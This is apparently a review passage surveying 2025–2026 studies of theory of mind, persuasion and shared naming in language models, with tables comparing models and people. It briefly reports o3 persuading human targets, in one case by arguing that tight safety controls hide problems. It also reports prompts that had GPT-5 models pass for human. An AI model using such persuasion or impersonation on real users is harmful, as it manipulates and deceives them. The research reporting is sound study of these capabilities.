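The persuaders were people and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and only facts could change its choice. In the other two experiments, the targets were people who either played a role with assigned values or relied on their own values.

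| Target | Persuader | Success, hidden | Success, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

When the target was a program, o3 did far better than people if it could see what the target knew and wanted, but no better than chance if it couldn't. In the hidden condition, o3 asked about 4.7 questions per game, compared with 6.1 for people, but it also disclosed 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5 for people. Disclosing five facts at random would succeed about 7% of the time, so o3's questions seem to have barely helped.

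Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 is good at calculating which facts will change a choice but bad at getting the information it needs to do so. People seem to have the opposite difficulty, since showing them the target's values didn't help. Moore and colleagues also suggest that people reason about mental states as causes of behaviour, whereas o3 only associates situations with strategies. The results don't establish this, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 might instead have failed because of limited planning or memory, or because it isn't used to such an unhelpful conversation partner.

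To ask a useful question, an agent also has to notice what it doesn't know. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) tested 28 models in a game where the right move may be to ask a teammate something, tell them something or pass. When the models had to choose a move without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Some newer ones did as well as people when they had to consider what others knew, but still failed when they had to recognise their own ignorance. o3 reasons before it answers, so the result may not apply to it directly.

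### Succeeding without modelling the partner

When the target was a person with assigned values, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game in the hidden condition and still succeeded half the time. Moore and colleagues checked what their program would have done if it had learned the same facts. It would have chosen the persuader's proposal in just 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a human. So both o3 and the human persuaders must have succeeded mostly by means other than picking the right facts.

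The targets' choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been, and 19% of the time they were better, so the targets weren't simply making mistakes. When two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck with its first preference, while a person may have been happy to go along with the persuader. People also volunteered information about what they wanted. In the experiment that used people's own values, a persuader could also try to change those values, as when o3 argued in one conversation that tight safety controls often hide problems.

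The samples with human targets were small, and o3's 94% comes from only 18 games. Moore and colleagues also excluded about 60% of the games in these experiments, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match their values. In the hidden conditions, o3's lead over human persuaders wasn't statistically significant, but o3 succeeded far more often than chance, which is enough to show that a model can influence someone without first finding out what they think.

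For the same reason, a model's success with a person isn't good evidence that it understands people. One remedy is to measure understanding and success separately within the same interaction. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) does this for repeated games. The opponents are programs that adapt by known rules, so the researchers can directly score a model's forecasts of their behavior, regardless of how much it wins.

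### When acting is no harder than answering

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally-Anne test by having the model create the false belief. For example, the model might have to make Olivia believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. One solution is to put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception. Some goals involve a belief about someone else's belief, and some tasks combine up to three goals.

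Each task also had a matching story test, in which the model read a story that ended with the goal achieved and answered questions about who believed what. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. Forty people did the acting version but not the story test.

| Player | Passed the story test | Achieved the goal by acting |
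|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| People | – | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

The four strongest models did about equally well on the stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best story score but achieved the fewest goals of the four, less than half as many as GPT-5.

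Even for a single model, the story score can be a poor guide to how well it acts. GPT-5 achieved the goal in 74 of the 102 tasks whose questions it got wrong. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks where they have to act. Another possible reason is that an agent can choose the simplest plan it can think of, while a reader has to follow the story it is given.

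GPT-5 did better than the human group, but the people were paid online participants who had passed two easy practice tasks. They also dragged pictures around a screen, while the models used text commands. Slater and colleagues had first tried a text version with people, who did surprisingly badly.

The characters in these tasks are also easy partners, because they go wherever the model sends them, have no plans of their own and never speak. The model is given all the information, so it doesn't need to ask questions. The same is true in the revealed condition of the persuasion game, where o3 also did well. Both results suggest that recent reasoning models can plan around other people's beliefs when they have all the information.

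Research on strategic games also gives some reason to doubt that newer models fail to act on what they know. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested how many steps of "she expects me to expect her to…" models could follow. In the condition that compared the models' stated beliefs about their opponent with their actions, the two almost always matched. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, it had misjudged how many steps it needed to compute, but it usually responded well to the opponent it imagined. Llama 3 failed in the reverse way at rock, paper, scissors.

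### Telling the right teammate in time

Tasks are much harder when a partner has private information. In EnactToM, Juneja and colleagues' set of simulated household tasks, each agent can enter only certain rooms, knows some things the others don't, and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach it. At the end, each agent also answers questions about what another agent knows, such as what state a teammate thinks the fridge is in.

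Juneja and colleagues first ran each task with all private information revealed to every agent, and kept it only if the agents succeeded. This check serves the same purpose as the informed agent in SymmToM. An AI agent wrote the tasks, using older ones as examples. Current models had failed 80% of the examples used for the standard set and 90% of those used for the hard set. The table gives the average success rate of a single run, in per cent.

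| Model | Standard: task done | Standard: questions right | Hard: task done | Hard: questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

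Juneja and colleagues emphasise that on the hard tasks, the models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly, but no model completed any task in all three runs. This comparison applies a stricter standard to the tasks than to the questions. Averaged over single runs, the models completed about 5% of the hard tasks. If the questions also had to be answered correctly in all three runs, the models would score about 16% on them, compared with 0% on the tasks.

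A large gap between answering and acting remains on the hard tasks, but not every model shows it on the standard ones. There, both Gemini models completed tasks at a higher rate than they answered questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. The hard set was bound to show low completion rates, because its author worked mostly from examples that models had failed to complete. The questions were not made harder in a similar way, and every model answered them better on the hard set than on the standard one. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how Juneja and colleagues chose the tasks. The percentages also imply only about 40 tasks per set, and three of the models had missing runs that counted as failures.

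Juneja and colleagues read 40 of the failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination of who knew what. In one, an agent told its partners which cabinet to use after they had put the object in the wrong one. In another, only one agent knew which table to use. It wrote to a teammate it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to the teammate it could reach. In a third, an agent kept asking a partner to do something in a room the partner couldn't enter.

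These look like failures to consider the other agent, but they could also come from poor planning when messages are limited. The check with all information revealed can't distinguish between these explanations, because it removes both the need for messages and the need to track who knows what. When Juneja and colleagues relaxed their rules on what the private notes could contain, so that some notes told the agents how to coordinate, the success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. This suggests that the agents could carry out at least some of the right plans but often didn't come up with them on their own.

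Some poor coordination may come from problems with protocols, tool use or design rather than with understanding a partner, according to *ToMAS* (2026), a test based on failures in teams of AI agents. The paper also cites research in which capable models coordinated poorly even when they had nothing to lose by helping. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), 16 vision-language models had to coordinate using nonverbal signals. Most didn't send signals that consistently pointed the right way, and the receiving agents often didn't act on good signals.

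### Have newer models closed the gap?

There is strong evidence that a literal score can't replace a functional one. Models from 2023 to 2026 have scored well on either measure and badly on the other, in several kinds of task. The evidence is much weaker for the more specific idea that models understand their partners but can't use what they understand. This describes Llama 3 in rock, paper, scissors quite well, but not Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose mistakes came from misunderstanding its partner.

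Newer models have clearly become better at choosing what to do when they are given everyone's beliefs. GPT-5's results are the best example, although the two Haikus it far outperformed were small as well as old. There is less evidence that newer models have improved at getting information from a partner or passing it on in time. Moore and colleagues had earlier tested o1-preview, the predecessor of o3, and found that it did well when it was given the target's mental states and badly when it had to ask about them. In the household tasks, o3 had the largest gap between answering questions and completing tasks on the standard set. The newer GPT-5.4 had no gap there, but mainly because it was worse at the questions; its completion rate was only five points higher than o3's.

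There is a theoretical case for optimism. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, agents that update their beliefs as they play will eventually learn to give nearly the best reply to one another. The proof concerns games that repeat forever, so it doesn't guarantee success when an agent has three messages left and its teammate is already carrying the object to the wrong cabinet.

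## Do people and models come to share ways of referring to things?

An agent with only three messages left needs words that its partner will understand straight away. People develop such words by talking about the same things repeatedly, as the tangram players did with "the ice skater". Psychologists call this process lexical entrainment. Partners reuse the same words for the same thing and usually shorten them over time.

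The repeated reference game is a good way to test whether models also come to share ways of referring to things. Each time the items reappear, researchers can count how many the matcher gets right, how many words or turns the pair needs, and how many words the pair reuses from its earlier descriptions. Any of these measures can mislead on its own, because a pair can gain accuracy by describing everything at greater length, save words by giving up, or repeat itself without having learned anything. But if accuracy rises while the descriptions get shorter and keep their key words, the pair is almost certainly building on what it said before.

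In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019), 83 pairs of people played a typed version of the tangram game. The computer privately marked one figure at a time for the director, so the researchers knew which figure each message was about and could track how each figure's name developed. Directors also adjusted to their partners, shortening a figure's description less if the matcher had picked the wrong figure last time.

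### Counting reused words

To measure reuse, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, compare each description of an item with the previous one:

overlap = content words that appear in both descriptions ÷ content words in the new description

Content words are words like "brown" and "handle", not "the" and "with". A repeated word counts twice only if it appears twice in both descriptions.

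Suppose a director first describes a basket as "round brown basket with small dark handles, shaped like a cooking pot". This has nine content words: round, brown, basket, small, dark, handles, shaped, cooking and pot. The next time, the director says "the brown cooking pot with the lid", which has four. Three of these (brown, cooking and pot) were in the first description, so the overlap is 0.75.

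Another common measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of different words that the two descriptions share by the number of different words in either. Here that is 3 out of 10, or 0.3. If the director had said only "the cooking pot", the first measure would have risen to 2/2, or 1, and the Jaccard index would have fallen to 2/9, or about 0.22. The Jaccard index thus gives a pair a lower score for dropping words, which is what people do when they settle on a name.

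Neither measure is enough to identify a good name. A director who repeated the whole first description word for word would score 1 on both. Zeng and colleagues therefore interpret overlap together with length. The two measures were strongly correlated in their data (0.87).

### Earlier models as speakers and listeners

In *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication* (Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues, 2019), people described photographs to a small neural network, which had to pick the right one from four similar photographs. The network adjusted its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after every description. Over six passes through the photographs, its accuracy rose from 37% to 93%, compared with 25% for guessing.

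The people, rather than the network, might have adapted, so Hawkins and colleagues gave the same descriptions to a copy of the network that couldn't adjust. The copy's accuracy stayed close to chance, which is good evidence that the original network learned. But the people had written those descriptions for a listener that was improving, and they might have tried harder with one that wasn't.

Large language models don't normally change their weights during a conversation, so they can adapt only by using the text of the conversation so far. Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested five models with similar sets of photographs. As a listener, GPT-4 improved over the game much as people do. As speakers, none of the models became more efficient unprompted, and GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus grew wordier. These three could shorten their descriptions and keep the wording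 stable, but only when told explicitly how to do it.

Training can also lead a model to shorten its descriptions. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to prefer the shortest description that a listener would still understand. In games with people, its descriptions became 41% shorter for photographs and 29% shorter for tangrams, while the listeners became more accurate. But the model did all the describing, so the experiment didn't test whether it would adopt a name that a person proposed.

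Two experiments from early 2026 compared pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs. People and models each took both roles, describing and matching. The experiments led to opposite conclusions about pairs of models.

### Twelve baskets and free chat

Zeng and colleagues published their study in January 2026. They used baskets because individual baskets have no obvious names. The director saw 12 baskets in a certain order, and the matcher had to pick out the same 12 from a set of 18 and put them in that order. The two could type to each other as much as they liked. They did this four times, with the same baskets in a new order each time, and kept the same roles throughout.

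The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with reasoning set to "none" so that it would reply quickly. It received the same instructions as the people, advice on communicating (for example, to be concise and to mention what sets a basket apart), and the full record of what the pair had written. The researchers told the human participants that their partner might be a person or an AI, but not which.

The final data covered 89 pairs: 32 with two people, 18 with two copies of the model, 22 with a human director and an AI matcher, and 17 with an AI director and a human matcher. The human pairs may be somewhat better than average, because Zeng and colleagues offered places to 53 and got usable data from 32, after removing sessions with signs of cheating or of participants not following the instructions.

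Pairs of people behaved as earlier research would predict. Their accuracy rose from 80% in the first round to over 90% in the fourth, and they used fewer words and turns as they went. More than half of the content words in each description came from the previous one. One pair settled on the name "scary rodent", which included a word from the matcher. Another pair identified a difficult basket as "the one we worked hard on last time", which only the two of them could have understood.

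Pairs of models were more accurate than people in the first round, but their accuracy then fell from 92.2% to 90.1%, 84.4% and 76.6%. They used about 1,355 words in the first round, three times as many as people did, and 1,384 in the fourth. The descriptions alone contained about 37 content words per basket in both rounds. Overlap stayed at about 0.6, but with descriptions this long, that mainly means the director kept listing the same features. AI matchers often repeated the whole description when they placed a basket and then asked whether they had the right one. Human matchers usually typed "done" or "got it".

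Pairs with a human director and an AI matcher started out less accurate than pairs in any other condition, and their accuracy didn't improve. They also needed the most words and turns. In one pair, the director described a rabbit-shaped basket and the model asked whether it was the one with little feet. The director adopted the model's word and mentioned the feet in later descriptions. In the fourth round, the director called it "the front facing rabbit with feet", and the model confirmed it as the rabbit with red eyes and little feet, bringing back the eye color, which the director had just dropped.

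Accuracy fell fastest with an AI director and a human matcher. It began at 85%, a little above the human pairs, and fell by about 15 percentage points per round, which would put it near 40% by the fourth round. The director's wording also became less stable. Its overlap was at the human level in the second round, then dropped as the model introduced new words for baskets it had already described.

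One of these conversations shows how the failure can look to the matcher. Two of the baskets were nearly alike. In the first round, the person asked for more detail and chose the right one. In the second, the person asked four more questions about the band around the rim and chose correctly again. In the third, the model described a different basket, shaped like a cat's head, so the work of telling the two similar baskets apart was wasted.

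After the first round, the AI director sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. A matcher who understands such a description perfectly will still put the basket in the wrong place. Some of the decline in accuracy therefore comes from ordering mistakes rather than from the partners failing to agree on what to call things, but Zeng and colleagues don't report how much. The steady length of the descriptions is better evidence that the model didn't entrain, because getting the order wrong wouldn't stop it from shortening them.

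### Ten figures and no conversation

The second experiment, in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, February 2026), used ten tangrams that resembled human figures. In each round, the computer marked one figure for the director, who sent the matcher a single description. The matcher chose a figure without being able to reply. Both partners then saw the target and the matcher's choice, and swapped roles. They played 50 rounds, going through the ten figures five times.

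Jones and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in October 2025 with reasoning set to "low". They gave it the same instructions that people saw, plus a note on how to format its answers. They recruited 168 undergraduates, of whom 109 finished the game. The instructions just said "partner", and people with an AI partner first had to wait for a while, as if the computer were looking for another player.

All three kinds of pair improved, but by very different amounts. Pairs of people went from 81% correct on the first pass through the figures to 93% on the fifth. Pairs of models started at 56%, rose to 86% on the second pass and reached 99% by the fourth. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%.

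Pairs of people shortened their descriptions from 20 words to 6, while pairs of models went from 58 to 56. Pairs of a person and a model ended at about 30 words, partly because people wrote longer descriptions for the model than for each other.

Jones and colleagues measured reuse with the Jaccard index. The score for human pairs rose from about 0.23 to 0.43. Pairs of a person and a model started at about the same level and rose to 0.3, while pairs of models ended at about twice the human figure. The comparison is a little unfair to people, because the index falls as descriptions get shorter, and the models' descriptions hardly shortened.

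In Jones and colleagues' game, the previous description of a figure may have come from the other partner. When it did, a mixed pair can have a high overlap only if the person takes up the model's words or the model takes up the person's. Overlap couldn't show this in Zeng and colleagues' basket task, because the directors never changed, so the scores compared each director's descriptions with that director's earlier ones.

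An exploratory analysis by Jones and colleagues suggests where this went wrong. In every combination of director and matcher except an AI director with a human matcher, directors tended to change their description of a figure less after a correct choice than after a mistake. There is little reason to change words that have just worked. GPT-5 did keep successful wording when its partner was another copy of itself, so it seems able to do so.

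### Where the two experiments agree

The table compares accuracy on the first and last pass through all the items.

| Pair | Zeng and colleagues, baskets | Jones and colleagues, tangrams |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 80% → over 90% | 81% → 93% |
| Two models | 92% → 77% | 56% → 99% |
| Human director, AI matcher | Lowest start, no improvement | 54% → about 70%, with roles alternating |
| AI director, human matcher | 85%, falling about 15 points a round | (included in the row above) |

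The results for people were almost identical in the two experiments, even though the items, participants and rules were different. By the end of both, mixed pairs did worst or nearly worst. The model's descriptions also started long in both experiments, and stayed long when it was paired with a copy of itself. With a human matcher, GPT-5.2 shortened its descriptions of the baskets after the first round, but then stopped shortening them and began changing the words.

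People noticed the difference. In the basket experiment, they rated their partner's capability at 4.7 to 4.8 out of 5 when the partner was a person and at 2.6 to 2.8 when it was the model. Human matchers rated how much the collaboration had improved at 4.9 with a human director and 2.1 with an AI director. In the tangram experiment, people rated human partners as more helpful and better at taking their perspective, using shared history and adapting to them.

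Most participants could also tell whether their partner was a person or an AI. On a scale from 0 (definitely AI) to 100 (definitely human), the basket players gave human partners 77 on average and the model 13. In the tangram game, 83% of those playing with GPT-5 thought their partner was an AI, compared with 12% of those playing with a person. The low ratings may therefore partly reflect participants' opinion of AI in general. But the mixed pairs also got more items wrong, which is reason enough to rate a partner poorly.

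People and models also tended to describe the tangrams differently. Jones and colleagues used a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, to sort the descriptions into analogies (such as "the ice skater"), geometry (triangles, angles and positions) and mixtures of the two.

| Pair | Analogy | Geometry | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 68% | 12% | 13% |
| Mixed | 24% | 23% | 52% |
| Two models | 5% | 38% | 57% |

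The same contrast appeared with another model in September 2026. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of people and agents describe the same tangram 40 times. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open vision-language model. Each round paired players at random. Both partners wrote a description, then saw each other's and a score for how similar the two were. When agents made up an eighth of the group, about 80% of the final descriptions compared the tangram to an animal, person or object. When agents made up three-quarters, 5% did, and typical words included "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

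Groups with a more even mix of people and agents had the most trouble agreeing. Compared with groups of people only, the final descriptions were 8% more alike when an eighth of the players were agents, but 23% less alike when a third were agents and 14.5% less alike when half were. When three-quarters were agents, agreement was high again, though the people were mostly moving towards the agents' wording. This resembles the result for pairs, in which two people or two models agreed more easily than a person and a model.

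The resemblance is limited because Chen and colleagues' players had to write similar things but didn't have to pick out a figure. The study therefore measured whether their wording agreed, not whether anyone understood. When the researchers used a much smaller version of Qwen for a third of the players, the groups agreed about as well as those with few agents. So mixing people and models doesn't always prevent agreement, and a more capable model can make agreement harder.

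### Where they conflict

Two experiments had opposite results on whether two copies of a model get better at this with practice. In one, accuracy fell by about 16 points over four passes, and in the other it rose by 43 points over five. Both models came from the same company within a few months of each other, so a simple difference in ability is unlikely to explain the results. The games also differed in many ways.

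| | Zeng and colleagues | Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 12 baskets, plus 6 that only the matcher saw | 10 tangrams |
| Passes through the items | 4 | 5 |
| Roles | Fixed | Swapped after every item |
| Communication | Free chat in both directions | One description, no reply |
| Feedback | After each pass | After each item |
| Director's job | Go through 12 baskets in order | Describe the marked figure |
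| Model | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5, low reasoning |
| Model's instructions | Same as people's, plus advice on communicating and a form to fill in | Same as people's, plus a note on format |
| Human players | Paid adults, average age 47 | Undergraduates |

Several of these could have produced the conflict. The marked figure is an obvious candidate because it prevented a director from describing things in the wrong order.

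Accuracy also started at very different levels. Baskets have colours, lids and handles, so a thorough description may be enough to identify one the first time, and pairs of models started at 92%, with little room to improve. Tangrams all consist of the same few shapes, which makes a geometric description hard to match, and accuracy started at 56%, with much more room to improve.

Feedback may have made that learning easier. A matcher in the tangram game was shown straight away which figure each description referred to. When it received nearly the same 56 words on the next pass, it could connect them with that figure. A basket matcher got feedback only at the end of the round, after placing 12 baskets.

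Free chat also left the models with much more text to keep track of. By the start of the fourth round, a pair of models in the basket game had written more than 4,000 words, much of it about handles and rims. A pair in the tangram game had written about 2,300 words by the start of its last pass. People in the basket game had far less to look back through because they wrote less than the models did, and they wrote less each round.

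The reasoning setting may matter too. Zeng and colleagues ran a few extra games between copies of GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on. Accuracy in the fourth round was between 92% and 100%, but it didn't rise steadily, and they ran each setting only once or twice.

Other studies of paired models don't settle the question. *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* (Zhao and Conwell, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. According to a summary in *TRACE* (Bingham, 2026), human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, and pairs of models developed nothing comparable. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded in 95% of rounds but failed more often in later ones. These agents swapped roles after each success and had reasoning set to "high", so taking turns and reasoning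 don't guarantee improvement. But their tangrams came in different colours, which made them easier to describe than Jones and colleagues' figures. Like the pairs in the basket game, these agents also started with very few mistakes to correct.

Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, Wang and Rambow (2026) tested some of them in August as matchers, using Zeng and colleagues' baskets and the 12 classic tangrams. GPT-5.4 played the director, working from descriptions that people had written. Even in its best condition, GPT-5.5 was 18.5 percentage points less accurate than people on the baskets and 40.5 points less accurate on the tangrams. Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 8.3 and 6 points behind. The true gaps are probably a little smaller, because Wang and Rambow took their human scores only from pairs that had done well.

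The main comparison covered a single pass through the items with no live human partner, so it doesn't show whether these models would do better with practice. But a pair with a matcher as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro would have little room to become more accurate, even on tangrams. If either experiment were repeated with such a model, the length and wording of the descriptions would be more informative than the number of correct choices.

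## When a pair's language converges, have they built common ground?

Suppose two partners both say "the dancer" for the same tangram. They may have come to see it the same way, with each believing the other does too. But one may just be copying the other's last message, or both may be reusing whatever worked before, without considering who is listening. If they are AI agents, someone may have told them to use short names. Two copies of the same model may also have produced the same name independently.

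Counting shared words can't show why a pair's language converged, because the words are the same whatever the cause. A researcher has to change something, such as the instructions or the partner, and see whether the words change too.

Even in people, the usual signs of common ground don't always appear together. *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies* (Bovet, Knutsen and Fossard, 2023) reviewed 23 studies of people doing matching tasks and found seven signs in use. Four describe the whole conversation: the number of words, the number of turns, the time taken and the amount of hesitation. The other three describe how speakers name things: whether they reuse names, whether they settle on a short label, and whether they say "the ice skater" or "an ice skater". A speaker who says "the" assumes that the listener knows which skater is meant.

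Studies of people with amnesia suggest that a speaker can sometimes develop a short name without consciously remembering that the partner knows it. In *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, four people with severe amnesia shortened their names for tangrams as quickly as healthy people did. But in several of the studies that Bovet and colleagues reviewed, people with memory problems were slower than others to switch to "the". *Evidence of Audience Design in Amnesia* suggests that they lacked explicit awareness that the names were shared. In other studies, people with amnesia also shortened their descriptions less than healthy people did, so the pattern isn't universal.

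### Ordering a model to be brief

An AI agent may use short names only because its prompt tells it to. Zeng, Paige and colleagues tested this in June 2026, in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, to find out why the two main reference-game experiments had disagreed about pairs of models. In 40 sessions, two copies of GPT-5.2 or two copies of GPT-5.5 matched baskets for five rounds. Some directors got general advice to "be concise but informative" and to prefer short turns. Others were told to make their descriptions as short as possible, and to use only one or two words in later rounds.

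| Model | Words per round with general advice | Words per round with orders to shorten | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,251 | about 465 | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 710 | about 173 | 75.6% |

GPT-5.5 followed the orders very well. Its 12 descriptions fell from an average total of 58.8 words in the first round to 32.7 in the fifth, or from about five words per basket to fewer than three. It used names like "tall cylinder" and "bunny red eye". By the end, all the content words in its descriptions came from earlier rounds, and accuracy was 97.5%. This looks just like lexical entrainment in people when measured by length, word overlap and accuracy.

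With only general advice, both models stayed wordy and shortened their descriptions only a little. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models can imitate entrainment but don't infer from the conversation that they can say less. Their conclusion seems fair, since people shorten their descriptions without being told to, whereas the models had been told that short turns were better.

However, the two prompts differed in much more than the order to be brief. The stricter one also included instructions for the director to write casually, adapt to the partner's style and pass for a human. It gave "the red one" as an example of an established name. It also included a made-up penalty for long messages, a half-second wait for the partner for each character.

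Some of the extra words were ones the researchers had requested in the general prompt. It gave the director a list of features to consider, including shape, size, material, handles, colour and texture, along with an instruction to encourage the matcher to confirm each choice. The matcher was instructed to explain which features it was using.

It would be useful to test the general prompt with only the instruction to shorten added, and then with only the mention of a waiting partner. If the models became briefer when told only that someone was waiting, they would at least be inferring the need for brevity from a reason.

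### Why had accuracy fallen?

In Zeng and colleagues' January experiment, paired copies of GPT-5.2 became less accurate from round to round. In June, accuracy was high for both models with both prompts. Even when told to shorten its descriptions, GPT-5.2 got 92.5% of the baskets right in the fifth round. Some of its errors may have come from the short names, since a label like "dark round basket" can fit several baskets in a crowded set.

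Accuracy stayed high with the general advice too, so the order to be brief can't explain the improvement. A likelier explanation is that Zeng and colleagues had corrected their software. In January, the picture of the current round's baskets came before all the conversation in the model's input, so by the fourth round, three rounds of text about the same baskets in other orders separated it from the director's next message.

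In June, the input followed the order of events. Each earlier round's conversation came with a picture showing which placements had been right or wrong, and the current picture came just before the next message. The matcher also got a single picture showing its choices so far and the available baskets, and a record of how its earlier guesses had turned out.

The way the software presented the pictures therefore probably caused much of the earlier fall in accuracy. This would also explain why some directors in January started describing baskets in the wrong order. But the researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much keeping the earlier pictures helped. GPT-5.2 was still wordy after the correction, which makes its wordiness better evidence of how the model communicates.

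The correction also casts doubt on the January results for mixed pairs. Accuracy fell fastest when the model described baskets to a person, but those pairs used the uncorrected software. No people took part in June, so it is unknown how much of that fall would remain with the corrected software. Mixed pairs also did badly in Jones and colleagues' tangram game, so the software is probably not the whole problem.

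The prompts also don't fully explain why the two earlier experiments disagreed. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, pairs of GPT-5 became almost perfectly accurate without being told to be brief, and their descriptions stayed long. Only the second experiment included that instruction. The prompts can explain when models shorten their descriptions, but the conflicting accuracy results probably had more to do with the software and the other differences between the games.

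### The same kind of order with a human partner

Jones and colleagues ran their second experiment to find out whether mixed pairs failed because of GPT-5's style. In a "Humanlike" prompt, they instructed GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and make them shorter as the game went on. They had copies of GPT-5 play each other and adjusted the prompt until the descriptions looked like people's. A description might start as "leaping dancer" plus details of the head, arms and legs, and later shrink to just "leaping dancer".

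The rules were the same as in the first experiment. The 142 participants formed 32 pairs of people, 39 pairs with GPT-5 using the original prompt, and 39 pairs with GPT-5 using the Humanlike prompt.

The prompt changed the model's style. Descriptions in mixed pairs were now as short as those of human pairs, and 53% were pure analogies, compared with 68% among human pairs in the first experiment. People rated this version of GPT-5 more highly than the original, and 59% thought it was human, which is no better than guessing. Only 12% had thought so with the original prompt, compared with 84% of people whose partner was human.

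The effect on the game itself was much smaller. Mixed pairs were more accurate with the Humanlike prompt than with the original, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Overlap didn't increase significantly. Pairs of people still did clearly better on both measures and rated their partners more highly.

Two copies of GPT-5 with the Humanlike prompt used short descriptions with high overlap and achieved high accuracy. This comparison wasn't part of the planned analysis. The researchers had also developed the prompt using games between copies, so it may have led the model to produce names that another copy would understand, whether or not a person would.

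A model that shortens its descriptions on a schedule may also do so before a person is ready, whereas people hold off on shortening theirs after a misunderstanding. With the Humanlike prompt, GPT-5 reused more words after a success than after a mistake. That is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5 gave a confused partner more detail.

### Does the wording belong to the partner?

Partners can also have similar wording without influencing each other. Healey, Purver and Howes (2014), in *Divergence in Dialogue*, showed this by alternating one person's turns from a real conversation with random turns from other conversations. Even these mismatched turns shared some words and sentence structures. Any claim about convergence therefore needs a comparison with people who never spoke to each other.

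Low overlap doesn't prove a lack of understanding either. After accounting for repeated words, Healey and colleagues found that people reused sentence structures from the previous speaker's turn less often than chance would predict. In one conversation, someone mentioned that it was Eileen's anniversary, and the other speaker replied, "Oh bugger Eileen!" The reply repeated only the name, but the second speaker had clearly understood.

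In June 2026, Wang and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to AI agents in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*. Their human data came from the KTH Tangrams corpus of spoken games between 42 pairs of people. The director sees a board of 20 coloured pieces with one highlighted, and the matcher has to find that piece. A correct guess earns a point, after which the partners swap roles, and a wrong guess loses two points. The researchers had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a typed version with pictures from one of the human games.

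They then created artificial pairs by combining rounds from two different real pairs. The two rounds had to be about the same piece, or the same shape in the human games, and come from about the same stage. If possible, the rounds also had a similar number of turns and the same outcome. Both speakers therefore had some experience of describing the piece or shape, but not with each other.

Wang and colleagues measured shared wording as the proportion of turns that contained at least one word or phrase both speakers used. They counted close variants, like "angular piece" and "angular shape", as the same expression.

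In real human pairs, about one turn in five did, and the odds were nearly seven times higher than in artificial human pairs. Among the agents, 97.9% of turns did in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones, so an agent's wording was about as close to a stranger's as to its own partner's.

This shows that high overlap between copies of GPT-5 is not evidence of common ground. It is much weaker evidence that the agents had no partner-specific wording, because scores were so close to 100% that real pairs had hardly any room to do better. The agents' turns averaged about 59 words, compared with 7 for people, and a turn that long will nearly always contain some shared expression. Another measure, which counted how much shared wording each round contained, did show a small advantage for real agent pairs in the middle of the game.

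The difference between real and artificial human pairs may also be somewhat exaggerated. Real pairs played 78 rounds on average, while artificial pairs had only about ten, so their speakers had far fewer chances to use the same phrase.

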